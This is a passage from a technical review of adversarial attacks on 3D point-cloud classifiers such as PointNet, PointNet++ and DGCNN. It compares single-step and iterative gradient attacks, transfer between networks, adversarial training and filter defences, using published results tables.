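All the results so far come from normalised steps or from a step of uncertain form. Published results for the literal sign step on undefended point-cloud networks seem to be scarce. The clearest are in *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026), which tested five networks on clouds of 2,048 points from ModelNet40 and from the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, whose real scans have background clutter and missing parts. PointMLP, the newest of the five, is built from simple fully connected layers with shortcut connections.

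| Network | ModelNet40, clean | ModelNet40, after a sign step | ScanObjectNN, clean | ScanObjectNN, after a sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.95% | 62.84% | 67.77% | 26.13% |
| PointNet++ | 91.25% | 73.46% | 79.46% | 32.27% |
| DGCNN | 91.41% | 80.88% | 76.75% | 45.77% |
| CurveNet | 90.32% | 84.72% | 76.27% | 54.51% |
| PointMLP | 89.67% | 77.11% | 78.87% | 51.28% |

The paper doesn't state the epsilon of this step. It gives 0.05 for the attack used in adversarial training, but that attack has a Euclidean limit, so the number doesn't apply here. Epsilon can be roughly estimated if the repeated sign attack in the same table had the same limit as the single step. That repeated attack left PointNet with 11.35% accuracy, and Sun and colleagues left it with 7.1% using a repeated sign attack at 0.01. This suggests an epsilon somewhere near 0.01, though the two repeated attacks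 differ in the number of steps and of points.

The networks in the table can still be ranked without the epsilon, since all five were presumably attacked with the same step. PointNet lost the most accuracy on ModelNet40 (27 percentage points) and CurveNet the least (under 6). PointNet also did worst in the tests by Huang and colleagues, where DGCNN and CurveNet did best on ModelNet40. Three research groups, using different steps, thus found PointNet weaker than PointNet++ against a single step on the full 40 classes.

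However, a small loss of accuracy from one step is weak evidence that a network is robust. DGCNN kept 80.88% accuracy after one step, but only 7.50% when the attacker repeated the step 20 times. The gradient at the clean cloud may be a poor guide to where DGCNN fails, possibly because the network's neighbour lists change.

All five networks lost much more accuracy on the real scans in ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40. PointNet's accuracy fell from 67.77% to 26.13%. If the clouds it had already misclassified stayed misclassified, the attack's success rate was about 61%, compared with 30% on ModelNet40. Alonso and colleagues attribute the lower accuracies on ScanObjectNN to the dataset's difficulty. A network that misclassifies a third of the clean scans probably has many others close to a class boundary, where a small step is enough to change the predicted class.

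The ScanObjectNN figures for the undefended DGCNN may be wrong. The paper prints the same ten numbers, to the second decimal, for a DGCNN that receives extra geometric features as input, so one of the two rows is presumably a copying error.

### Transformers and state-space networks

Transformers and state-space networks are newer types of point-cloud classifier. Transformers combine information from other points, weighted separately for each point, while state-space networks process the points as a sequence and update a running summary. Even fewer one-step results are available for these networks.

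*Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information* (Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues, 2024) gives what may be single-step results for undefended networks on ModelNet40. Under an attack the paper calls IFGM, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 89.58% for Point Transformer, from 87.64% to 74.59% for PointNet, and from 89.38% to 86.91% for DGCNN. The printed formula for IFGM is a single sign step, but the text describes an iterative method. Losses this small would be unusual for an iterative attack unless the budget was tiny, so the formula may be right. The paper gives no budget, so the transformer's loss of 4 points can be compared only with the losses of the other networks in the same table, where DGCNN lost less, at 2.5 points.

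More recent work on these families has mostly tested whether clouds made to fool one network also fool another. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) tests clouds made on DGCNN against two transformers and the state-space network Mamba3D. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) includes the transformer PCT and the state-space network PointMamba, with budgets of 0.18 and 0.45. Such results don't give the accuracy these networks would lose to a sign step computed from their own gradients. There may be no published figure for that loss in state-space networks.

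### Voxel and multi-view networks

*A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers* (Su, Gadelha and colleagues, 2018) compared point-cloud, voxel and multi-view networks on ModelNet40 and concluded that PointNet, a point-cloud network, was the hardest to fool. A voxel network receives a grid of small cubes, each with a number for how full it is, and a multi-view network receives pictures of the object from several directions.

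A single gradient step was not always enough to make the network choose a particular wrong class, so the attack repeated the step up to 1,000 times. It used the smallest limit on the change to each input value, between 0.001 and 0.9, that produced the chosen error. The attack on the multi-view network used a version that computes six views directly from a voxel grid, so that gradients could pass between the pictures and the object's shape. The 400 test cases came from five objects in each of the 40 classes, with two target classes per object.

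| Network | Cases fooled, of 400 | Average smallest epsilon | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 379 | 0.045 | 86.8% |
| Voxel network | 370 | 0.061 | 85.6% |
| Multi-view, not pretrained on images | 290 | 0.041 | 84.4% |
| Multi-view, pretrained on images | 399 | 0.006 | 88.2% |

These numbers don't support the conclusion very well. The attack fooled PointNet slightly more often than the voxel network, and at a smaller epsilon. But Su and colleagues themselves warn that the epsilons aren't comparable, because one limits how far points move and the other limits how much the fullness of a cube changes. The choice of target classes may also have made PointNet easier or harder to fool than the other networks, since the targets were the classes that the multi-view and voxel networks, respectively, rated least likely for each object. PointNet might have rated a different class least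 likely.

Su and colleagues think PointNet's "orderless aggregation", its max-pooling over points, probably explains its robustness. But the multi-view network also uses max-pooling, over its views, and its pretrained version was the easiest network to fool. If pooling protects PointNet, the protection may depend on having a thousand or more points to pool instead of six pictures. The two multi-view networks differ only in their pretraining, yet the attack failed in 110 cases on the network without pretraining and in only one case on the pretrained network, so training can matter at least as much as the form of the input.

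## What repeating the step adds

A repeated-step attack moves the points a short distance, computes a new gradient on the moved cloud and steps again. Ten steps take about ten times as much computation as one, but on undefended networks they cause many errors that a single step with the same perturbation budget does not.

### Step size, projection and starting point

The usual form of the attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). With a limit of $\epsilon$ on the change in each coordinate, Sun and colleagues write it as

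$$X_{t+1} = \Pi\left(X_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_t))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of one step and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the cloud to the nearest allowed position. (Despite the word "descent", the attacker raises the loss.) For a limit on each coordinate, the projection is simple clipping. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, a coordinate that began at 0.30 has to stay between 0.25 and 0.35, so when a step takes it to 0.37 the program sets it back to 0.35. For a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the program shrinks all the displacements by the same factor. A Chamfer budget has no such simple rule, because one point's contribution depends on which clean point is nearest to it.

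Sun and colleagues take 200 steps of $\epsilon/10$ on undefended networks. Each coordinate can therefore travel a total of $20\epsilon$, ten times the width of the allowed range, so a coordinate that first moves the wrong way has plenty of steps left to reverse direction. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the clean cloud and takes $T$ steps of $\epsilon/T$. A coordinate then reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, and the attack never needs a projection.

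PGD often starts from a random position inside the allowed region, as in Sun and colleagues' comparison of pooling operations. An attacker can run it from several starting positions and keep whichever result fools the network. On PointNet, a random start also moves the points that max-pooling had excluded, some of which may then supply a maximum and receive a gradient.

### New winners in the max-pooling

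Suppose that each step lowers the largest value by 0.6 in the earlier channel, where three points have the values 0.2, 1.9 and 0.4. After three steps the 1.9 has become 0.1, and the point with 0.4 supplies the maximum. The gradient computed on the moved cloud includes that point, so the fourth step can lower its value too. A single long step would have left the pooled value at 0.4.

Recomputing the gradient helps the attack on PointNet++ and DGCNN for a similar reason. Each new gradient is calculated using the groups or neighbour lists that the network uses for the moved cloud.

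The number of steps an attack needs also depends on the pooling. Sun and colleagues ran PGD on normally trained PointNets with max, sum and median pooling, averaging the loss over 100 runs from random starting points. With median pooling, the attack took many more steps to raise the loss. A short attack could therefore overstate the median network's robustness.

### One step against ten

Liu and colleagues ran the whole-cloud normalised step once and ten times on the same networks, with a nominal epsilon of 1 in both cases. On ModelNet40, repeating the step raised the attack's success rate from 58.8% to 90.1% on PointNet and from 36.5% to 96.4% on PointNet++. Clean accuracy is about 90%, so after the ten-step attack PointNet still classifies about 9% of all clouds correctly and PointNet++ about 3%.

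PointNet++ looks much more robust than PointNet after one step and somewhat less robust after ten. With roughly 2,200 attacked clouds per network, neither gap is likely to be chance. If the ten-step attack fooled every cloud that the single step fooled, the single step accounted for 65% of the ten-step attack's errors on PointNet but only 38% on PointNet++. A possible explanation is that the gradient computed on the clean cloud becomes inaccurate sooner in PointNet++, where moving the points changes the groups, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

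Repetition also makes the choice of normalisation less important. With ten steps, the per-point version succeeded on 88.1% of the ModelNet40 clouds for PointNet and 96.6% for PointNet++, both within about two percentage points of the whole-cloud version. The only sizeable gap remaining is for PointNet on the 16 classes of ModelNet-Unique, where the whole-cloud version reached 74.2% and the per-point version 64.5%.

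Against PointNet on ModelNet-Unique, ten steps fooled more clouds than one, even though they moved the points less. The average length of the perturbation was 0.6 after ten whole-cloud steps and 1.0 after one. For per-point steps, it was 0.7 after ten and 1.2 after one.

A length of 0.6 implies smaller steps than the full epsilon in the printed formula. Suppose the program used steps of 0.1. Ten of them in a straight line would reach 1.0, and ten at right angles would reach 0.32. A length of 0.6 would require an average angle of about 73 degrees between steps, which would make the clean gradient a poor guide to the later steps. The program may instead have stopped as soon as the label changed, which would also shorten the path.

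### Accuracy as the budget grows

Zhang and colleagues measured how PointNet's accuracy fell as they increased the Chamfer budget of their repeated attack, the Pointwise Gradient method. The last column gives success rates, calculated from these accuracies, on clouds that the network had classified correctly.

| Chamfer budget | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean clouds) | 89.20% | |
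| 0.01 | 86.58% | 2.9% |
| 0.02 | 59.21% | 33.6% |
| 0.03 | 39.38% | 55.9% |
| 0.04 | 29.25% | 67.2% |
| 0.05 | 9.25% | 89.6% |
| 0.06 | 0.00% | 100% |

Sun and colleagues give a second curve, for 200-step PGD with a limit on each coordinate.

| Epsilon per coordinate | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean clouds) | 88.3% | |
| 0.01 | 7.1% | 92.0% |
| 0.025 | 3.5% | 96.0% |
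| 0.05 | 1.3% | 98.5% |
| 0.075 | 0.0% | 100% |

The budgets measure different things, but one comparison is possible at an epsilon of 0.01. No point can then move more than 0.0173, so the Chamfer distance, as Zhang and colleagues define it, can't exceed 0.0173. PGD left PointNet with 7.1% accuracy within that limit. The Pointwise Gradient method, with a larger Chamfer budget of 0.02, left it with 59.21%.

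The first curve therefore reflects the attack as much as it reflects PointNet. A Chamfer budget should favour the attacker, because sliding points along the surface uses so little of it, but the attack reduced accuracy far less. Its step size may have been too coarse. The curve is also uneven. Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points between 0.03 and 0.04 and by 20 between 0.04 and 0.05, a larger difference than sampling noise would explain on 2,468 clouds.

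The PGD result agrees better with that of Liu and colleagues. With 1,024 points, an epsilon of 0.01 limits the perturbation's length to 0.55, close to the 0.6 they measured. This match is only approximate because they measured the length on the 16-class subset. The success rates on ModelNet40 are also close, at 92.0% and 90.1%. The random jitter that Qi and colleagues added when training PointNet is about twice as long as these perturbations.

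Sun and colleagues report PGD results for PointNet alone and for the same PointNet behind an outlier filter and an upsampling network, but they don't specify which version supplied the gradients. At 0.01, the bare PointNet kept 7.1% accuracy and the protected one 5.4%, which would be odd if the gradients came from the bare network. If they came from the protected one, a direct attack on the bare network would presumably leave it with less than 7.1%.

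More recent attacks succeed so often that success rates are almost useless for comparing undefended networks. In *Less Is More* (2025), PGD with no limit on the perturbation size moves all 1,024 points and succeeds on 100% of the clouds for DGCNN and other networks. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of at least 99.8% on ModelNet40 for PointNet, DGCNN, CurveNet and the transformer PCT, with 50 steps and a limit of 0.16 per coordinate.

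At that point, perturbation length is more informative than the success rate. The best attack that Chen and colleagues tested, SubAttack, needed an average length of only 0.16 on PointNet, or 0.005 per point (root mean square), in clouds scaled to a unit cube. At each step it moves only the groups of points whose movement should do the most damage for the least distortion, and it moves each point in proportion to its gradient. Its loss also drops to zero once the wrong class leads the true one by a set margin, so the loss stops pushing the cloud further.

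### Which network resists best

Zhang and colleagues found that DGCNN was more robust than PointNet, which was more robust than PointNet++, but they suspected that DGCNN gives the attacker unreliable gradients.

The perturbation lengths reported by Chen and colleagues support DGCNN's advantage over PointNet on ModelNet40 but not on ScanObjectNN. On ModelNet40, SI-Adv, an older attack in their comparison, moved DGCNN's clouds by 1.10 on average and PointNet's by 0.56. SubAttack, a better attack, cut these lengths to 0.30 and 0.16. DGCNN's clouds still had to move nearly twice as far, which suggests that poor gradients were not its only protection. However, both attacks use gradients, so they could share the same weakness. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, SI-Adv moved DGCNN's clouds by 0.92 and PointNet's by 0.57, but SubAttack reversed the gap, with 0.14 for DGCNN and 0.22 for PointNet.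 The 20-step sign attack of Alonso and colleagues also left DGCNN with less accuracy than PointNet, even on ModelNet40.

Jung and colleagues found a different order in 2026. After 100 steps on ModelNet40, their IFGM attack left PointNet with 12.5% accuracy, DGCNN with 32.3% and PointNet++ with 51.1%. Their PGD results follow the same order. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, accuracy under IFGM was 2.8% for PointNet, 19.9% for PointNet++ and 21.5% for DGCNN.

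The PointNet++ figures on ModelNet40 look more like a failed attack than like robustness. In the same test, PointNet++ kept 80.9% accuracy under Perturb, the attack by Xiang and colleagues that searches for the smallest displacement. But *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, which calls this attack 3D-Adv, reports 100% success with it on PointNet++. The way the program picks the first group centre may explain the difference. If it picks the centre at random, the same cloud gets different groups on each pass, and a cloud pushed just past a class boundary may get its correct label back on the next pass. Jung and colleagues don't specify how their program picks the centre.

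These results don't reliably rank the three networks. On ModelNet40, PointNet needed less movement than DGCNN under every attack Chen and colleagues tried, but on ScanObjectNN it needed more under three of the ten attacks. They report no lengths for PointNet++.

### What a failed single step leaves open

When a single step fails to change the label, there may be no perturbation within the budget that changes it. There may also be one in a direction that the clean gradient doesn't show, or one that the step jumped over. A single step can't distinguish these cases. A repeated attack tries many more positions, and the results above show that the first case is rare for undefended networks at the usual budgets.

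Accuracy after one step is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under a stronger attack with the same budget. The bound is often very loose, as it was for DGCNN in the test by Alonso and colleagues. How loose it is also varies between networks, so single-step accuracy can rank them in the wrong order, as it did with PointNet and PointNet++.

A repeated attack, like a single-step one, gives only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, because a better attack might find more errors. Against PointNet on ModelNet40, SubAttack needed less than a third of the point movement that SI-Adv needed, even though SI-Adv already had a success rate of 100%.

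### Clouds made for another network

An attacker who can't see inside a network can make clouds that fool a different network and hope they also fool the target. Single-step clouds have sometimes transferred better than clouds made with repeated steps. Liu and colleagues tested transfer with whole-cloud attacks on ModelNet-Unique. Of the clouds that fooled PointNet, 30.6% of the single-step ones and 14.7% of the ten-step ones also fooled PointNet++. From PointNet++ to PointNet, the shares were 29.3% and 10.0%. The researchers attribute the difference to overfitting, saying that repeated steps exploit details of the source network that the other network doesn't share.

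The selection of clouds explains part of the gap. Each percentage counts only clouds that had already fooled the source network, and the single step produces fewer of these. It fooled PointNet on 39.8% of clouds, presumably those closest to a class boundary, and these may be close to a boundary in PointNet++ as well. As a share of all clouds attacked on PointNet, the single step fooled both networks on 12.2% ($0.398 \times 0.306$) and the ten-step attack on 10.9% ($0.742 \times 0.147$). For attacks made on PointNet++ and transferred to PointNet, the shares are 10.6% and 9.2%. Measured this way, the single step's twofold or threefold advantage shrinks to little more than one percentage point, which could be chance. The ten-step attack also moved the clouds less, at least on PointNet. A fairer test of overfitting would use the same clouds for both attacks and give the perturbations the same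 length.

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer with their repeated attack at a Chamfer budget of 0.03, first in its plain form and then with momentum. Momentum adds each new gradient to a running total and moves the points along the total:

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + \frac{\nabla p_y(X_t)}{\|\nabla p_y(X_t)\|_2}, \qquad X_{t+1} = X_t - \alpha v_{t+1}.$$

The minus sign lowers $p_y$, the probability of the true class. With $\mu$ set to 1, old gradients keep their full weight. Directions that recur from step to step build up, while those that keep changing tend to cancel.

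They too kept only clouds that the source network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The table gives the second network's accuracy on those clouds before and after the attack.

| From | To | Plain, before and after | Momentum, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | PointNet++ | 94.63%, 94.21% | 80.30%, 5.46% |
| PointNet | DGCNN | 88.57%, 87.01% | 90.07%, 4.80% |
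| PointNet++ | PointNet | 89.79%, 83.01% | 91.35%, 2.28% |
| PointNet++ | DGCNN | 84.42%, 81.56% | 93.74%, 2.84% |
| DGCNN | PointNet | 92.63%, 87.53% | 80.81%, 9.09% |
| DGCNN | PointNet++ | 95.89%, 94.63% | 71.21%, 19.70% |

The perturbed clouds hardly transfer unless the attack uses momentum, in which case the second network misclassifies 72% to 98% of the clouds it had classified correctly before the attack.

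The accuracies before the attack show that the two tests used different clouds. The paper doesn't give the number of clouds, but the momentum percentages fit sets of exactly 604 for PointNet, 879 for PointNet++ and 198 for DGCNN. Even with 198 clouds, a drop from 71.21% to 19.70% is too large to be due to chance. In the momentum test, the second network misclassified up to 29% of the selected clouds before the attack. If Liu and colleagues counted such clouds as successes, their transfer rates are too high.

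It is less certain that momentum found better directions. With $\mu$ equal to 1, the steps get longer as long as the gradients agree. Ten steps in a constant direction cover $55\alpha$, compared with $10\alpha$ for the plain attack. The momentum attack may therefore have carried clouds far past the source network's boundary while the plain attack stopped just beyond it, even though both had the same budget. Reporting the Chamfer distances that the clouds actually reached would help to settle this, but the paper gives only the limit. (The momentum attack that Sun and colleagues describe takes the sign of the running total, which keeps every step the same size.)

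Attacks that stop close to the decision boundary transfer badly to other networks. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* reports that 3D-Adv fooled its source network on nearly every cloud, but fooled other networks on only 0.07% to 3.12% of clouds. Raising the limit per coordinate from 0.18 to 0.45 made little difference, as expected for an attack that looks for the smallest change.

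Repeated steps can transfer better than a single step. In *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made adversarial clouds on PointNet, DGCNN and PCT with a budget of 0.32 and tested them on the classifiers PointNet++, CurveNet and PointConv. Repeated FGSM had a higher success rate than single-step FGSM in all nine pairings. The rates were 78.0% for repeated and 68.2% for single-step FGSM from PointNet to PointNet++, and 72.3% and 45.2% from PCT to CurveNet.

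These rates can't be compared with the others because Zhao and colleagues count every wrong label among all the clouds, so a network with 90% clean accuracy would score 10% without any attack. The repeated attack also changed the clouds more, by Chamfer distance, in six of the nine pairings. Some of the distances are hard to explain. Single-step clouds made on PointNet should be the same whichever network receives them, but their reported Chamfer distance is 0.029 for PointNet++ and 0.006 for CurveNet. The results give reason to doubt that single steps transfer better in general, but they don't establish the opposite.

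High transfer rates may also require large changes to the object. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) reports that most attacks commonly fooled an unseen network less than 20% of the time. Three methods, including the paper's own, reached up to 70% for some pairs of networks. The paper's method bends the object as a whole.

Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer between PointNet and an ordinary image network, using handwritten digits. They turned each pixel into a point, with its position as the x and y coordinates and its grey value as z. An attack that cut PointNet's accuracy to 21% lowered the image network's from 99.1% to 60.8% once they had converted the clouds back into images. In the other direction, images that fooled the image network every time left PointNet with 98.9% accuracy. The conversion may account for some of this difference.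 An attack on the image changes only grey values, so it moves points only along the z axis, whereas an attack on the cloud can also move points sideways and leave blank pixels behind.

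## What single-step accuracy says about defended networks

A defence can make single-step accuracy an even looser upper bound on accuracy under a better attack. A network can be trained to withstand that particular step, or can have a gradient that gives the attacker a poor search direction, and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

### Training on single-step attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Liu and colleagues trained PointNet from scratch in this way, using the whole-cloud normalised step. At every iteration they computed the step for the current weights and averaged the loss over the clean and the moved clouds:

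$$J_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[J(X) + J\left(X + \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)\right],$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the clean cloud and $\epsilon$ is 1. The attack changes as the weights change, but it is always a single step from the clean cloud.

They also tested two filters that discard points before an ordinary PointNet classifies the cloud. One is the outlier filter described earlier. The other removes the 100 most salient points, meaning those whose movement would change some class score the fastest. This filter is based on the assumption that an attack mostly moves such points. The table shows the share of clouds that PointNet misclassified on the 16 classes of ModelNet-Unique.

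| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outliers removed | Salient points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Whole-cloud step, single | 39.8% | 7.3% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| Whole-cloud step, repeated | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| Repeated, clipped to the mean spacing | 45.2% | 32.6% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Repeated, projected onto the surface | 4.3% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
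| Per-point step, single | 14.1% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 12.9% |
| Per-point step, repeated | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| Saliency-map attack | 40.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% |

Adversarial training removed more than four fifths of the errors caused by the step used in training, but only half of those caused by ten such steps. It hardly helped against ten per-point steps. One per-point step caused 7.9% errors in the trained network and ten caused 59.1%, so someone who tested it with only one might mistake it for robust. Liu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training does not transfer well to perturbations with a different distribution.

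The projected attack even did slightly better against the trained network, but the difference amounts to fewer than 35 clouds. (Liu and colleagues mention that fewer than 100 clouds fooled the trained network in the single-step test, which puts the number attacked below about 1,370.)

The defenses appear to reduce accuracy on clean clouds only slightly, by 0.5% for adversarial training and 2.6% for the outlier filter. The zero in the first column suggests that these figures cover only clouds that the undefended network classified correctly. They therefore leave out any clouds that only the defended network gets right, so the true loss of clean accuracy could be even smaller.

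The result also depends on which network supplies the gradient. Of the clouds that fooled the undefended PointNet after ten whole-cloud steps, 11.7% also fooled the adversarially trained one, or about 9% of all the clouds attacked. When the attack used the trained network's own gradient, 37.1% of the attacked clouds fooled it. Testing the defence only on clouds made to attack the undefended network would therefore have understated the attack's success rate by a factor of about four.

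### Higher accuracy on attacked clouds than on clean ones

In the Defense-PointNet experiment on 16 ShapeNet classes, Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained PointNet by alternating between batches of clean clouds and attacked versions of the same clouds. The trained network was more accurate on attacked test clouds (94.92%) than on clean ones (93.04%).

Their own method adds a discriminator, a small network that learns to detect from PointNet's 1,024 pooled features whether a cloud has been attacked. At the same time, PointNet learns to produce features that the discriminator cannot use to distinguish clean clouds from attacked ones. This version scored 94.08% on clean clouds and 96.35% on attacked ones.

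An attacker can always leave a cloud unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack within a budget can never exceed clean accuracy. The attack here raised accuracy, so it was far from the worst case for these networks, and the 94.92% and 96.35% figures are not useful measures of their robustness.

The two gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The adversarially trained network misclassified 200 of the 2,874 clean test clouds, and its gain of 54 clouds means the attack must have corrected at least 27% of those errors. Defense-PointNet misclassified 170 clean clouds and gained 65, so the attack must have corrected at least 38% of its errors.

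Label leaking, an effect that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio named in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) and found in image classifiers, could explain this. The attacker computes the step from the true label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. Single-step perturbations are simple and predictable, so a network trained on many of them can learn to recognise the pattern and predict the label from it. The paper recommends single-step attacks that don't use the true label.

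The effect can help only on clouds the network would otherwise misclassify. If the network already predicts the true label, a step computed from the true label is the same as one computed from the prediction, so it adds no new information.

If the step was the raw gradient, as the printed formula implies, label leaking would be worse. Other things being equal, a misclassified cloud with a probability of 0.1 for the true class would move 90 times as far as a correctly classified one with 0.99. The attack would barely move most of the correctly classified clouds and would mark the misclassified ones most strongly. Zhang, Liang and colleagues did not test for label leaking, so this remains a guess.

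A simple precaution is to leave unaltered any cloud that the network already misclassifies and count it as an error. Under that rule, the reported totals imply an accuracy under attack of between 88.0% and 93.0% for adversarial training and between 90.4% and 94.1% for Defense-PointNet. This removes the impossible result, but the test would still use only the step and the epsilon, 0.1, used in training.

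Single-step training can also fail without this warning sign. The network that Liu and colleagues trained did worse on attacked clouds than on clean ones, but attacks with repeated steps still fooled it. In *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter described an abrupt version of this failure for images, which they called catastrophic overfitting. During training, accuracy under repeated-step attacks can suddenly fall to almost zero while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high.

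They also found that single-step training can work well if the step starts from a random position near the clean input. Results on point clouds give this some support. Sun and colleagues trained PointNet this way on ModelNet10, a ten-class data set, with one step of 0.05, and it kept 27.3% accuracy under 200-step PGD at the same epsilon. The same kind of training left 16.8% on the real scans of ScanObjectNN. Both figures are low, but an undefended PointNet kept only 1.3% on ModelNet40. The data sets differ, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

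### Nine ways to pool

Sun and colleagues' comparison of pooling operations provides the best evidence of how far a single-step test can mislead. They trained nine versions of PointNet, all without the alignment subnetworks, on ModelNet40 with 7-step PGD at an epsilon of 0.05. The versions differed in how they combined the features of 1,024 points into one list.

Max, median and sum pooling have no weights to learn. Three attention-based operations, ATT, ATT-GATE and PMA, learn how important each point is and take a weighted sum. The other three, FSPool, SoftPool and DeepSym, sort the features by size before combining them, so the network can learn what to do with the largest value in a channel, the second largest and so on. DeepSym, which Sun and colleagues designed, passes each sorted channel through a small five-layer network.

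FGSM in this study takes a single step using the sign of the gradient. BIM is the basic iterative method, and MIM is BIM with momentum. BIM, MIM and PGD each took 200 steps. The last column shows the lowest accuracy under three black-box attacks, which used only the network's outputs and up to 2,000 queries per cloud. Every attack had an epsilon of 0.05.

| Pooling | Clean | FGSM | BIM | MIM | PGD | Lowest under black-box attacks |
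|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 80.5% | 72.8% | 24.3% | 23.5% | 16.1% | 53.4% |
| Median | 84.6% | 77.6% | 23.3% | 14.5% | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 44.4% | 33.5% | 37.5% | 25.1% | 52.7% |
| ATT | 73.5% | 43.1% | 33.1% | 35.0% | 22.1% | 55.9% |
| ATT-GATE | 75.1% | 43.9% | 34.2% | 33.9% | 23.2% | 55.8% |
| PMA | 73.9% | 47.2% | 31.9% | 30.1% | 25.4% | 53.4% |
| FSPool | 82.8% | 61.3% | 45.4% | 48.0% | 29.8% | 69.9% |
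| SoftPool | 79.8% | 62.1% | 47.6% | 45.1% | 30.1% | 68.5% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 61.4% | 52.5% | 55.4% | 33.6% | 72.1% |

Choosing among the nine pooling operations by FGSM accuracy would select median pooling, which has the lowest accuracy under PGD. Max-pooling ranks second under FGSM and second to last under PGD.

FGSM accuracy ranks seven of the nine networks in nearly the same order as PGD accuracy, but it badly misranks the other two, max and median. Over all nine networks, the rank correlation between FGSM and PGD accuracy is about −0.08, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Without max and median, it is 0.96. Among the remaining seven, only DeepSym and SoftPool swap places, and they are just 0.7 points apart under FGSM.

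Max and median are the two operations that take each channel's value from a single point (or from the middle two, for the median of an even number). Once the selected points move, points that the clean gradient left out can be selected instead. With median pooling, this limits how far the step can raise or lower the channel's value. Suppose five points have the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in some channel. Raising the middle value by 1, to 1.3, raises the median only to 0.4, and lowering it by 1 lowers the median only to 0.2. With max-pooling, the limit applies only when the step lowers the value.

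The gaps between FGSM and PGD accuracy fit this account. The gap is 19 to 22 percentage points for sum and attention pooling, where every point contributes and the gradient at the clean input covers them all. It is 28 to 32 for the sorting operations, which use many points but change when the order of the points changes. It is 57 for max pooling and 70 for median pooling. Sun and colleagues say only that FGSM, as a single-step method, has limited ability to find adversarial examples.

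Median pooling probably weakened the training as well as the test. Because PGD raises the loss slowly with median pooling, the seven steps that Sun and colleagues used may have produced only mild attacks to train on. That would explain why this network has the highest clean accuracy of the nine and the lowest accuracy under PGD. Even the 7.5% may be too high, because in a related experiment with 20-step training, accuracy with median pooling was still falling after 1,000 steps of PGD, while the other networks had usually levelled off by 200.

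The attack works better with max-pooling, but the training still adds little robustness. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the gradient reaching only one point per channel, which leaves the features of all other points out of the update. When they trained with 20 steps instead of 7, and without randomly rotating the objects, accuracy under PGD was only 18.5% with max-pooling, compared with 47.0% with DeepSym.

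Even without PGD, the black-box results would have been a reason to doubt some of the FGSM accuracies. An attacker who has the gradient should do at least as well as one who doesn't, yet all three black-box attacks did more damage than FGSM to the networks with max and median pooling. All three did less damage than FGSM to the other seven networks. The comparison isn't quite fair, since FGSM takes one step and the black-box attacks make 2,000 queries, but max and median pooling were also the two networks whose FGSM accuracy was most misleading.

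An iterative attack can also be a weak test. DeepSym kept 52.5% accuracy under BIM and 33.6% under PGD, with the same epsilon and number of steps. BIM starts from the clean cloud and moves each coordinate by 0.00025 per step, whereas PGD starts from a random position and moves each coordinate by 0.005. A paper that reports only "200 steps at 0.05" omits settings that changed accuracy by about 19 percentage points here.

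### Tests that take the defence into account

If a network uses a filter as a defense, the attacker can compute the gradient with or without the filter. Liu and colleagues describe no attack that takes their filters into account, so their results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter or ignores it.

One proposed explanation for why filters work is that the points hidden by max-pooling stay in place, so they can still represent the shape after the filter removes the points the attack moved. This is plausible when the attack targets the network without the filter, but an attacker who includes the filter can look for changes that survive it.

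Sun and colleagues tested two published defences against attacks adapted to them. DUP-Net removes outliers and then uses a second network to add new points to the cloud. It classified 84.5% of the attacked clouds correctly when the attack was optimised against the bare PointNet, but none when the attack was optimised against the whole defence. GvG-PointNet++, which detects and masks suspicious parts of a cloud, kept 25.2% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used, at the smallest of their three budgets. Accuracy was 7.5% when the attack also targeted the detector, and zero under a version of that attack with a limit of 0.05 per coordinate.

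DUP-Net did make attacks harder. The successful perturbations had an average length of 1.62, about twice the 0.77 needed against PointNet alone. A filter that forces larger changes has some value, but the perturbation length measures that value better than the 84.5% does.

Alonso and colleagues placed an outlier filter in front of five undefended networks, and their results on ModelNet40 show how much the filter's measured effectiveness can depend on whether the attack takes one step or several.

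| Network | Sign step, no filter | Sign step, filter | 20-step PGD, no filter | 20-step PGD, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 62.84% | 70.79% | 11.35% | 42.91% |
| PointNet++ | 73.46% | 72.29% | 11.55% | 45.46% |
| DGCNN | 80.88% | 75.08% | 7.50% | 49.11% |
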